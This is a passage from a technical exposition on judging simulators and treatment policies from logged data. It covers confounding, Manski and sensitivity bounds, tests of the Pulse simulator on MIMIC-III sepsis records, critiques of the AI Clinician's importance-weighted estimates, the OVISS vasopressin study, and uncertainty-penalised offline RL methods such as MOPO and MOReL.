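The definition does not fully cover a simulator that advises doctors partway through a treatment. Suppose doctors have chosen the first two doses and want to know what a third would do. They may have chosen those doses because of something they noticed but did not record, so their patients may differ from patients with the same readings on whom the same doses were imposed. Cornish and colleagues point out that a simulator can be right about patients whose doses were imposed and wrong about patients whose doctors chose the doses.

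### Why the records cannot certify it

If doctors sometimes depart from a sequence of treatments, even unlimited records are not enough to determine what would happen if everyone received that sequence, unless we add assumptions. This is true even if doctors follow the sequence 99% of the time, whereas in the junction example the robot never turned right.

The proof constructs a second world that produces the same records as the first. Patients who received the sequence have the same outcomes in both worlds. Patients who received something else also have the same recorded outcomes, but they would have responded differently to the sequence in the second world. The records don't show this difference because nobody observes that response, yet imposing the sequence on everyone would give different results in the two worlds. A procedure that used the records to certify a simulator in the first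 world would therefore also certify it in the second, where it is wrong.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) gives a clinical example of how this can mislead. A drug causes weight gain only in patients who have a certain enzyme. Doctors identify these patients from a laboratory result and prescribe the drug only to them, but the result never enters the database. To add some numbers, suppose 40% of patients have the enzyme and the drug makes them gain 5 kilograms. Everyone in the records who took the drug gained 5 kilograms, but giving it to all patients would produce an average gain of 2. A simulator that wrongly predicted 5 would therefore match the records better than one that correctly predicted 2.

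Such errors can easily arise with sepsis records. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, note that emergency patients often have no previous record at the hospital. An undiagnosed heart condition can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and therefore the antibiotics, and also make death more likely. The records would then make late antibiotics look more harmful than they are.

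### Logs without this problem

Confounding disappears if the experimenter randomises the actions, as in a clinical trial, or if the log contains every reason for each action, apart from chance events unrelated to the outcome. A robot log meets the second condition if a program chose the actions from recorded inputs, perhaps with added noise. It may not if a human operator chose them while watching the workspace directly and the log kept images from only one camera.

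Cornish and colleagues prove that deterministic dynamics are also enough, provided the recorded history and the actions determine what happens next. In a log of Go games, the position and the move determine the next position, so it doesn't matter why the player chose the move. A video of a first-person game may not meet this condition, because it may not show everything that affects the next frame, and the player may be heading for a cave they found before the recording began.

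These conditions remove confounding but do not supply missing actions, such as the right turns in the all-left log.

### Bounds that allow for any hidden factor

Even without such conditions, records can show that some predictions are wrong. The method for doing this comes from the economist Charles Manski. His *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1989) set limits on a treatment's average effect without assuming anything about who receives it, requiring only that the outcome have a known range.

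Score a patient 1 for recovering and 0 otherwise. Suppose doctors give a treatment to 70% of patients, and 60% of those recover. Let q be the share of the remaining patients who would have recovered with the treatment. If everyone received it, the recovery rate would be

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × q = 0.42 + 0.3q.

The records contain no information about q, but q must lie between 0 and 1, so the recovery rate must lie between 0.42 and 0.72. A simulator that predicts 0.8 is wrong, because q would have to be about 1.27. A prediction of 0.5 requires q to be about 0.27, which is possible, but the records can't confirm it because they are equally compatible with 0.45 and 0.7.

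The interval is 0.3 wide, which is the share of patients who did not get the treatment. Molinari (2020) explains in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* that more records of the same kind would estimate the two ends more precisely but would not bring them closer together. A different kind of data could narrow the interval, such as a trial in which more patients receive the treatment.

These worst-case bounds can refute a prediction about one treatment, but they can't establish which of two treatments a planner should prefer. Suppose the other 30% of patients all received an alternative, and half of them recovered. If everyone received the alternative, the recovery rate would lie between 0.15 and 0.85. The original treatment's recovery rate could therefore be higher by as much as 0.57 or lower by as much as 0.43. Molinari shows that the interval for such a difference always includes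 zero.

### Following a sequence of treatments

The simplest way to apply Manski's method to a sequence of treatments is to treat the whole sequence as one action. The interval's width, as a fraction of the outcome's range, is then the share of patients who did not follow the whole sequence. If patients receive the usual treatment 70% of the time in each hour, independently of the other hours, 24% of them follow the usual course for four hours, and the interval covers 76% of the range.

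Doctors' decisions are often easier to predict once we know how a patient is doing. A second dose may be rare overall but routine for patients whose blood pressure stays low after the first. We would therefore like to restrict the comparison to those patients, but nobody knows how blood pressure would have responded in a patient who never received the first dose.

Cornish and colleagues solve this by checking each patient's readings only until the treatment departs from the sequence. Suppose doctors give 80 of 100 patients a first dose, and blood pressure stays low in 40 of them. Doctors then give a second dose to 36 of those 40 and to nobody else. Since 36 of the 100 patients followed the two-dose sequence, an interval calculated without the blood pressure readings covers 64% of the range.

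To study patients whose pressure stays low after a first dose, the new method drops the 40 whose pressure rose. It keeps the 20 who missed the first dose, because their pressure might also have stayed low after it. Of the remaining 60 patients, 36 followed the sequence. The method assigns the other 24 the worst possible outcome for the lower bound and the best possible outcome for the upper bound, so the interval shrinks to 40% of the range.

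The narrower interval applies to a narrower group of patients, which can help an engineer find where a simulator fails. Cornish and colleagues prove that these bounds cannot be tightened without more assumptions, because each end of the interval is the true value in some possible world that produces the same records. They also show that when measurements are continuous, the group must cover a range of readings, since general bounds for patients with one exact reading can be no tighter than the limits assumed for the outcome at the start.

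### The records and the dosage grid

The records came from MIMIC-III, a database of vital signs, medications, laboratory results, notes and survival for critical-care patients at one large hospital (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). Cornish and colleagues selected 11,677 sepsis cases recorded between 2001 and 2012 and followed each patient hourly for the first four hours in intensive care. They excluded patients with missing hourly vital signs in those hours.

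Each action combined a dose of intravenous fluid with a dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Both doses had five levels, zero and four ranges divided at the quartiles of the nonzero doses, which gave 25 possible actions per hour.

All 25 actions appear in the data, but very unevenly. Patients received neither fluid nor vasopressors in 36% of the 46,708 patient-hours, and no vasopressor in 86%. The highest vasopressor dose range without fluid occurred in only 145 hours, or 0.3%. For an action that rare, worst-case bounds across all patient-hours would exclude only 0.3% of the outcome's range. The 25 actions also allow 390,625 four-hour sequences, far more than the number of patients.

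Cornish and colleagues therefore tested only some of the treatment sequences. They used 583 patients to choose which comparisons to make and the other 11,094 to make them. They grouped patients by sex, by four age bands and by whether the measurement of interest was above or below its median at each hour. They kept every combination of group and treatment sequence found in at least one of the 583 patients, which gave 721 combinations across 14 physiological measurements. For each combination, they tested two hypotheses, that the simulator's average was too low and that it was too high, for a total of 1,442.

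Blood chemistry has no natural scale from 0 to 1, so each measurement needed a range. The range ran from the 20th to the 80th percentile among matching patients in the set-aside group, and any real or simulated value outside it was moved to the nearest end. The tests therefore concern averages of these adjusted values. Moderate changes to the range made little difference to the number of rejections.

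Pulse then produced 26,115 simulated patient histories. Cornish and colleagues rejected a prediction only if the confidence interval for the simulator's average did not overlap the interval for the relevant bound. Their intervals are valid for any sample size, and they adjusted for multiple testing so that the chance of even one false rejection was at most 5%.

Testing this cautiously requires a lot of data. In the earlier example, the prediction of 0.8 is 0.08 above the upper bound of 0.72. If the sample averages equalled the true values, a single test would need about 1,150 patient records and as many simulated patients to reject the prediction. At the strictest threshold among 1,442 tests, it would need about 3,430 of each. A test can therefore fail to reject a wrong prediction because the bounds are wide or because the sample is small.

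### What the tests rejected

The tests rejected 85 of the 1,442 hypotheses, with at least one rejection for nine of the 14 measurements. Tests based on Manski's original bounds, which do not use the intermediate readings, rejected 22 of 690. The table gives the number of rejections and the number of tests for every measurement with at least one rejection under either method.

| Measurement | Cornish and colleagues' bounds | Manski's bounds |
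|---|---|---|
| Chloride | 24 of 94 | 1 of 46 |
| Sodium | 21 of 94 | 9 of 46 |
| Potassium | 13 of 94 | 0 of 46 |
| Skin temperature | 10 of 86 | 9 of 46 |
| Calcium | 5 of 88 | 0 of 46 |
| Glucose | 5 of 96 | 1 of 46 |
| Arterial carbon dioxide pressure | 3 of 70 | 0 of 46 |
| Bicarbonate | 2 of 90 | 1 of 46 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 2 of 154 | 0 of 46 |
| Arterial oxygen pressure | 0 of 78 | 1 of 46 |

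Pulse's values for each rejected measurement were consistently either too low (chloride and skin temperature) or too high (sodium and glucose). Developers can investigate errors like these, and users can avoid relying on the affected outputs.

None of the 162 tests of heart rate or the 172 tests of breathing rate produced a rejection, but that is not evidence that Pulse simulates them well. Similarly, a rejection rate of 6% does not mean that the other 94% of the predictions were right. The number of rejections rose from 85 to 281 with a less conservative way of computing confidence intervals, which is only approximately valid in finite samples.

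Many of the rejections may result more from the simulations' starting values than from how Pulse responds to treatment. The version in the study let users set a patient's age, sex, weight, heart rate, breathing rate, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure. Everything else started at a default value. Of the 85 rejections, 83 concern measurements that started at a default, and the other two concern systolic blood pressure. If a simulated patient starts with the wrong amount of chloride, the average chloride level may still be wrong hours later, even if Pulse simulates the effects of fluids correctly.

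The doses may also have contributed to the rejections, because real patients in the same cell of the grid received a range of doses, while Pulse always used the median dose for that cell. The rejections are still evidence that Pulse, set up in this way, gives wrong averages for these patients, but they are weaker evidence about the responses to treatment that matter most for planning.

### Close to the records but still wrong

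Cornish and colleagues made the obvious comparison between the simulator's average and the average for patients who actually received bicarbonate, in two groups over four hours. The simulator's average was closer to the recorded one in the group where their test rejected the simulator after the first hour. In the other group, where the discrepancy was larger, the test did not reject it at any hour.

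The bounds can rule out a prediction close to the recorded average while allowing one farther away. If 95% of patients received a treatment and their average outcome was 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the true average for everyone lies between 0.57 and 0.62. A prediction of 0.65 is therefore wrong, even though it is only 0.05 from the recorded average. If only 30% received the treatment and their average outcome was the same, the true average lies between 0.18 and 0.88, so a prediction of 0.8 could be correct even though it is 0.2 from the recorded average.

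The results for glucose were similar. For two combinations of patients and treatments, the histograms of real and simulated values looked almost the same, but the test rejected the simulator's average in only one of them. These examples show that closeness to the records is a poor guide to whether a prediction about imposing a treatment can be true. They do not establish that the predictions the test failed to reject were accurate.

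Cornish and colleagues acknowledge that they chose patient groups ad hoc, and suggest that an automated search could focus on regions where failures seem likely. They also assume that future patients will respond to treatment as patients did when the hospital collected the records. If the mix of illnesses changes, or other parts of care improve, a rejected prediction could become correct and one that was not rejected could become wrong.

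### Assuming a limit on hidden factors

An engineer who finds the worst-case bounds too wide can add assumptions one at a time and report how much each one narrows them. One possible assumption about how treatment works is that a higher dose never makes any patient worse. In the earlier example, 70% of patients received a treatment and 60% of them recovered. Suppose this treatment was a high dose, and the other 30% received a low dose, with half recovering. Under the assumption, at least half of the low-dose patients would also have recovered on the high dose. This raises the lower bound from 0.42 to 0.57, which refutes the prediction of 0.5. That refutation may be mistaken if the high dose harms some patients.

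Sensitivity analysis instead assumes a limit on how strongly hidden factors can influence the choice of treatment. Namkoong and colleagues express this limit as a number, Γ, based on earlier work by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum. If two patients have identical records but different hidden conditions, the odds that one receives the treatment can be at most Γ times the odds for the other. When Γ is 1, there is no confounding. As Γ grows without limit, the bounds approach Manski's.

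In our example, 60% of treated patients recovered, so their odds of recovery were 1.5 to 1. If Γ is 2, the odds that an untreated patient would have recovered with treatment must be between half and twice that. The share q is therefore between 0.43 and 0.75, and the recovery rate if everyone were treated is between 0.55 and 0.645. A simulator that predicts a recovery rate of 0.5 could be right only if Γ were at least 4.1. Doctors can then discuss whether any unrecorded condition could influence their decisions that much. But, as Taufiq notes, no one can verify the assumed limit from the records alone.

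Even moderate confounding can cause large errors when it affects every decision. Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment that has no effect. Suppose half of all patients have a hidden condition that guarantees recovery, and the rest never recover. Each hour, doctors treat patients with the condition two-thirds of the time and the others one-third of the time, which corresponds to a Γ of 4. Among patients treated in any given hour, 67% recover. Among those treated in all four hours, patients with the condition outnumber the others by 16 to 1, so 94% recover. An analyst who ignored the hidden condition would conclude that continuous treatment nearly doubles the recovery rate.

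To get useful bounds over several decisions, Namkoong and colleagues assume that hidden factors affect only one of them. They tested this in a small sepsis simulator, separate from Pulse, in which giving antibiotics on arrival was better than withholding them. They generated data with a Γ of 5 for that first decision. Their method supported antibiotics for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while a simpler bound stopped doing so at 1.75. In a real hospital, the method would require every later decision to depend only on recorded information, which they argue is plausible for sepsis because trained staff follow standard protocols based on vital signs and laboratory results once treatment is under way.

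## Treatment policies for sepsis judged from past patients

Pulse predicts measurements such as chloride and blood pressure, but doctors also want to know which treatment would save the most patients. The best-known attempt to learn this from hospital records is the AI Clinician. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) fitted a transition model to intensive-care records, used it to plan doses, and estimated that the resulting policy would keep more patients alive than the doctors had. Nobody had followed that policy, so the estimate depended entirely on off-policy evaluation.

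### A model made by counting

The records covered 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III, the database used to test Pulse. Komorowski and colleagues divided up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps, each with 48 variables such as vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm grouped steps with similar readings into 750 states, and two more states represented death and discharge. The 25 actions were combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, as in the Pulse study.

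The team built the world model as a table of transition probabilities, which they estimated by counting. If 100 patients in one state received a certain dose and 30 of them were in another state four hours later, the probability of that transition is 30%. The 13,666 training patients, with about 14 steps each, supplied around 197,000 transitions for 18,750 pairs of state and action. That is about ten per pair on average, and far fewer for rare doses. The team therefore dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the planner could choose only among treatments that doctors gave fairly often.

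The reward was 100 if a patient survived and −100 if the patient died, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. The planner calculated the value of every state under its current policy, switched to any action with a higher value according to the table, and repeated both steps until the policy stopped changing.

Komorowski and colleagues then evaluated the policy on a second database, with 79,073 admissions to 128 hospitals. Their median estimate of its value was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the doctors' 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

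Converting policy values into mortality rates gives a rough idea of how large this benefit would be. If stays last T steps on average and a share m of patients die, a policy's value is about 0.99^T × 100 × (1 − 2m). With T = 14, the doctors' value corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% in the records, and the AI policy's value corresponds to about 1%. Even if the AI policy shortened stays so much that discounting no longer mattered, its value of 84.5 would correspond to a mortality of 8%, half the actual rate. Komorowski and colleagues noted that attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years.

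### Reweighting past patients

These values came from importance weighting, which uses past patients who received the treatment the target policy would have chosen. At each step, the analyst divides the probability that the target policy would choose the patient's actual dose by the probability that doctors would. The product of these ratios over all steps is the patient's weight. The basic estimate is the average, over all patients in the log, of each patient's outcome multiplied by their weight.

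Suppose the target policy recommends one dose in each state, and doctors choose that dose with probability 0.5 at each of ten steps. The probability that a patient's treatment matches the policy at every step is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so about 10 of 10,000 patients match. Each matching patient has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the rest have a weight of zero. If 10 patients match and 8 of them survive, the estimated survival rate is 8 × 1,024/10,000, or 82%. If 12 match and 10 survive, the estimate is 102%, which is impossible.

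This estimator gives the right answer on average over many logs if the logs have overlap and no hidden confounding, and if the analyst knows the doctors' treatment probabilities. Hospital analysts have to estimate those probabilities, and small errors multiply across steps. If the estimate at each step is 0.50 but the true probability is 0.55, a ten-step weight is wrong by a factor of 2.6.

Weighted importance sampling, which Komorowski and colleagues used, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. The two estimates above become 8/10 and 10/12, and no estimate can fall outside the possible range. The method is biased, though. If the log contains only one patient, the weight cancels out and the estimate is that patient's outcome under the doctors' treatment. The bias disappears as the number of matching patients grows, but a log of 10,000 patients with ten steps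 each may not contain enough matches.

Analysts use the effective sample size to measure how much data remains after weighting. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Ten patients with equal weights give an effective sample size of 10. If one of 100 patients has a weight of 100 and the other 99 each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is only 3.9.

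A policy closer to current practice is much easier to evaluate. Suppose the target policy raises the probability of the recommended dose from 0.5 to 0.6. Each step then multiplies a patient's weight by 1.2 or 0.8, so no patient's weight falls to zero. The table gives the approximate effective sample size from 10,000 patients. The AI Clinician's longest records have 18 steps.

| Steps | Always give the recommended dose | Give it 60% of the time instead of 50% |
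|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 9,600 |
| 5 | 313 | 8,200 |
| 10 | 10 | 6,800 |
| 18 | 0.04 | 4,900 |

### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, examined a similar policy in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), a few months before the AI Clinician paper appeared. On average, 25 of the 3,855 test patients in MIMIC-III had a weight above zero. Those patients were unusual, staying for an average of 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action in each state matched only 167 patients.

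With one of the weighted estimators, never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy. To see how this can happen, suppose 900 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill and 100 are severely ill. Doctors leave half of the mild cases untreated but only 1% of the severe ones. On average, the log will contain one untreated severe case, with a weight of 100 so that it represents all the severe cases. But 37% of such logs will contain none, and the weighted estimate will then be the survival rate of the untreated mild cases alone. When treatment is decided over several steps, severe cases left untreated at every step are so rare that the log will almost certainly contain none.

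In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out the same oddity in the AI Clinician's results. A policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 runs that Komorowski and colleagues had published. Jeter and colleagues argued that the weighting largely ignores difficult cases in which the AI policy and the doctors disagree.

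In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed that the no-drug estimate reflects only the healthiest patients. They denied that their policy benefits from the same bias, because it gives more vasopressor than the doctors did. This shows that the policy is not simply withholding treatment, but a policy that gives more drugs can still match mainly with patients whose stays were short and uncomplicated.

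The developers had also softened the policy for evaluation, so that it followed its own recommendation 99% of the time and chose among the other 24 actions 1% of the time. This gives every patient a weight above zero. But if doctors are equally likely to choose the recommended dose or a particular alternative, a patient who receives the alternative once has a weight about 2,400 times smaller than if they had received the recommended dose. A few patients can still dominate the estimate, so the number of nonzero weights would be a poor measure of sample size here.

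Lower mortality among patients whose doses matched a policy's recommendations is also weak evidence for that policy. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses, and found the same U-shaped curve for a learned policy, a random one and one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most recommended doses were also close to zero compared with the largest doses that doctors gave, so a large gap usually meant a very sick patient, whichever policy was being tested.

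Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the system and reported that their version recommended no treatment over many hours for a patient with dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues objected that the rebuilt version was a very different model, based on only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. Its advice for one patient is therefore little evidence about the original. Jeter and colleagues also criticised the use of four-hour steps, and this criticism does apply to the original. Blood pressure can fall, prompt a dose and recover within a single step, so the data can appear to show a patient with normal pressure receiving a vasopressor. The developers accepted that four hours was coarse and called it a compromise with the available data.

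They also described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. In its defence, they reported that more than 5% of doctors had taken the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states. This supports the model's estimates of single steps, but it does not show that any patients followed the policy for a whole stay.

### Estimating survival inside the model

Model-based estimation does not need whole matching sequences. The analyst runs the target policy in the fitted model and averages the simulated outcomes. The model must be accurate for every state and action the policy reaches.

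In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, doctors choose the recommended dose half the time. Suppose a patient survives only by avoiding a crisis at all ten steps, and the recommended dose gives a 98% chance of avoiding one at each step. At any step, 5,000 patients receive that dose. A model can estimate the chance of avoiding a crisis at each step from those 5,000, multiply the ten estimates, and predict 82% survival with a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. Estimating survival directly from the ten patients who received the recommended dose at every step gives a standard error of about 12 points.

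The extra precision comes from assuming that the risk at one step does not depend on earlier doses. Suppose the drug accumulates, so that after five recommended doses in a row, the risk of a crisis with the next one is 10% instead of 2%. True survival under the policy is then 53%. But in the log, only 1 patient in 32 has just had five such doses in a row, so the average risk among patients who receive the dose is only 2.25%, and the model predicts 81% survival. Resampling the patients and refitting the model, a common way to compute a confidence interval, would still give a standard error of about half a percentage point.

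This is why model-based estimates tend to look more precise. They replace variance, which shows up in a confidence interval, with bias, which may not. An analyst who looked for this particular error could find it in the log. About 156 patients received the recommended dose at all of the first six steps, and they would have about 16 crises at the sixth, where the model predicts 3 or 4. If the harm began only after nine doses in a row, only ten patients' records could reveal it.

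Gottesman and colleagues found this combination of low variance and high bias in their model. Its estimates varied much less than the weighted ones but put the learned policy's value at about 70. With their discount of 0.95 and an average stay of 13 steps, the value would be about 51 even if the policy prevented every death. To reach 70, it would have to cut the average stay to about seven steps as well as preventing every death.

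Jeter and colleagues asked for evidence that the AI Clinician's transition table fitted the data. Komorowski and colleagues replied with a simulation of 2.5 million patients treated under the doctors' policy, whose mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in reality. Under that policy, a table made by counting reproduces the overall death rate of its own training records almost automatically, because the number of patients entering each state equals the number leaving it. The agreement is a useful check on the programming but provides little evidence about the AI policy.

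Models can still have a statistical advantage. In *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, Zhang and Jiang (2025) study environments where the agent only partly observes a hidden state and the target policy may use the whole observation history. They prove that in several such settings, model-free evaluation, which estimates a policy's value without modelling how the environment changes, needs an impractical amount of data. A simple model-based method succeeds in some of the same settings.

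One reason a model could help is that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, while the same transition rules apply to all of them. The result concerns environments whose observations, over one step or several, reveal enough about the hidden state. It does not justify trusting a table that treats each of 750 clusters of readings as a patient's complete state.

### Correcting the model with real outcomes

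Doubly robust estimation uses importance weights to correct the model's prediction. For a single decision, it multiplies each patient's weight by the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes, averages the results over all patients, and adds that average to the prediction. Suppose a model predicts 90% survival with a dose that doctors give at random to 50 of 100 patients, and 40 of the 50 survive instead of the predicted 45. Each of the 50 has a weight of 2 and the other patients have a weight of 0, so the correction is 2 × (40 − 45)/100, or −10 percentage points, and the estimate becomes 80%. For a sequence of treatments, the estimator makes a similar correction at every step.

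With enough data, the estimate is right if either the model or the weights are right. Hidden reasons for the doctors' choices can make both wrong. Like importance weighting, the method is also weak over long sequences, because corrections to the later steps depend on a few patients with very large weights. If the log contains no such patients, the model's error remains.

In Gottesman and colleagues' experiment, the learned policy appeared to outperform the doctors when evaluated with a weighted version of this estimator. The advantage disappeared when they used weighted importance sampling without a model. They concluded that some of the model's overestimation of the policy's value had carried over into the first result.

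### Selecting models and estimators

An analyst usually has several candidate models and estimators but no true value to compare them with. Held-out prediction error, the obvious criterion, mostly measures accuracy on the treatments that doctors gave most often. In the example of the accumulating drug, a model that used the last five doses would reduce the estimated survival rate from 81% to 53% but would reduce held-out error only slightly, because few patients received the dangerous sequence.

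The state definition alone can change the policy. When Gottesman and colleagues reran their clustering with 100 groups and different random starting points, the resulting policies matched the first one on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, the match fell to 14%.

Another approach is to accept a precise but possibly biased estimate only if it lies within the confidence interval of a less biased one. This works poorly when few patients match. With the accumulating drug, about five of the ten matching patients would survive, giving a 95% interval from 19% to 81%. The model's prediction of 81% would narrowly pass, although it is wrong by more than 25 points. The check on patients with six doses in a row is much more powerful, but the analyst has to think of running it.

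Analysts can also test an estimator on policies whose ranking they already know. If it ranks withholding treatment from septic patients above ordinary care, they have good reason to distrust its other rankings. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the other rankings are right, because the estimator's errors may differ from one policy to another.

Komorowski and colleagues built 500 candidate models from different random samples and clusterings, then chose the policy with the highest 95% lower confidence bound. This favours policies with reliably high estimates over those with one lucky result, but choosing the highest of 500 bounds still partly selects for luck. If each bound had a 5% chance of being too high, about 25 of the 500 would be. Testing the policy on a second database was a sensible precaution, since a policy that was merely lucky in the first should do worse there. But this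 does not remove errors common to both databases, such as those caused by unrecorded reasons for treatment.

The result also depended on the estimate of the doctors' policy. When the team kept the AI policy fixed and estimated the doctors' policy from 500 different clusterings, the AI policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound for 66.4% of them.

### How data needs grow with the horizon

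Collecting more records would reduce sampling error, but the number required can grow exponentially with the length of treatment. In *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) study passive collection, where researchers must fix the logging policy before any data arrive. They show that even with the best logging policy, finding a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible takes on the order of A^min(S−1, H)/ε² episodes in the worst case, where A is the number of actions, S the number of states and H the number of steps in an episode.

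A combination lock problem shows where the exponent comes from. In each of L states, one action leads to the next state and every other action leads to a dead end. The last state leads to a reward of unknown size. Under any logging policy, at least one action in each state has a probability of 1/A or less. If that action is always the one that leads onward, an episode reaches the reward with a probability of at most 1/A^L. It therefore takes about A^L logged episodes to reach the reward once, and the reward must be reached about 1/ε² times to measure it to within ε. The chain cannot be longer than the episode, which has H steps, and one of the S states must be the dead end, so the exponent is the smaller of H and S − 1.

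With 5 actions and 10 steps, reaching the end once takes nearly 10 million episodes. A researcher who could adjust the actions along the way would need at most about 50, because they could try each of the five actions at every step and repeat the ones that worked. This is a larger version of the building where only a right turn leads the robot to the next junction.

The exponent stays small when there are few states, however long the episodes last. With three states, it is at most 2. Starting from a nearly optimal policy does not remove the exponential growth in the worst case. Xiao and colleagues also observe that the promising results on standard benchmarks almost always come from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy, which they consider unrealistic.

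Sepsis treatment is probably less extreme than a combination lock, since patients who receive different doses can still reach similar conditions later. The bound therefore can't be used to estimate how many records a hospital needs. It does show that, without some knowledge of how treatments affect later states, there is no general guarantee that a large enough hospital database will make long treatment plans learnable.

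### Vasopressin, and tests at the bedside

In the more recent *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to make a much smaller decision. For patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, it decides each hour only whether to add a second, vasopressin. They trained the policy on 3,608 such patients and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. It would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients, whereas doctors did so in 31%.

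Using weighted importance sampling, the researchers estimated that the policy's reward was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% interval, 15 to 52). In a separate analysis, the adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when the doctors' action matched the policy's. Testing in several hospital systems is a clear improvement on using a single database. But for the 628 patients set aside from the original hospitals, the interval for the difference in reward ran from −48 to 129. The results were also no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or weighted the components of the reward equally.

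The choice of reward matters because the policy maximises more than survival. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal by Hrishee Vaidya, explains that each hour alive adds one point and death subtracts 20. On these two components alone, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies after 44. Vaidya also notes that the training method can choose actions that no doctor took in a similar situation, and does not penalise them.

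Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both treatment and death to explain away the reduction in deaths. The minimum risk ratio for each association, called the E-value, was 1.46. The same calculation for the end of their confidence interval closest to no effect gives about 1.27. The records omitted the source of the infection and how soon doctors brought it under control, and either could plausibly have associations that strong.

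Decisions to stop treating a dying patient pose a similar problem. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026), in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?*, argue that current models cannot distinguish reversible sepsis from sepsis at the natural end of life. The AI Clinician's developers had tried to exclude patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment by dropping those who came off vasopressors by the end of the record and died within the next 24 hours. Patients who came off vasopressors and survived stayed in the data, which may make stopping the drugs look safer than it was.

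A randomised trial would avoid these problems, and Kalimouttou and colleagues say that their rule needs one before doctors use it. The AI Clinician has come closer to clinical use, though without a test of whether it saves lives. The protocol for Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* describes an observational study in four intensive-care units to check that the software runs reliably. A follow-up, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), was planned to run the system in real time with 64 participants and finish by June 2023. Its registry entry lists its status as unknown, and neither team appears to have published a randomised trial of its policy.

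## Planning from fixed datasets with penalties for uncertainty

The AI Clinician's developers dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which kept their planner away from treatments that doctors rarely gave. This simple form of pessimism depends on counting, which doesn't work for a robot whose joint angles and speeds never take exactly the same values twice. Offline model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a world model from a fixed log and trains a policy inside that model, needs another way to tell where the model is reliable. The usual approach is to train several models and distrust predictions that look uncertain.

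Researchers have tested these methods mostly on a set of logs called D4RL. In its locomotion tasks, three simulated bodies (halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d) have to run forward. The "random" logs come from an untrained policy and the "medium" logs from a partly trained one. The "mixed" logs contain all the data a policy collected while training up to a certain level, and the "medium-expert" logs combine data from a fully trained policy and a weaker one. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. Every score comes from running the finished policy in the simulator, which makes it a closed-loop test.

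### Subtracting a penalty or ending the rollout

Two methods from May 2020 set the pattern. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, lower the reward wherever the model seems unreliable:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Here u(s, a) estimates the model's error for action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a warehouse robot compares two ten-step plans. The model predicts a reward of 6 per step on the familiar left-hand route, with uncertainty u = 0.2, and 7.5 per step on the right-hand route, with u = 1. Without a penalty, the right-hand plan scores higher, 75 to 60. Subtracting λu from each step's reward with λ = 3 puts the left-hand plan ahead, 54 to 45. The robot switches to the left-hand plan once λ exceeds about 1.9. If the right-hand route's actual total reward is 30, the penalty has prevented a serious mistake, but if the model's predictions were correct,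 the robot gives up 15 in reward.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. It trains four models from different random starting weights and measures the largest distance between any two models' predictions of the next state. If that distance is above the threshold, the simulated robot moves to a state called HALT, where it receives a low reward forever. Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty allows the robot to take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states, whereas the threshold ends such a plan at once.

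Kidambi and colleagues also trained a policy in a learned model without any safeguard. Its real performance at first rose to about the level of earlier methods, but on all three bodies it could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of improvement, which is consistent with model exploitation. With the HALT state, performance rose fairly steadily, and the policy's value in the pessimistic model never went far above its real value.

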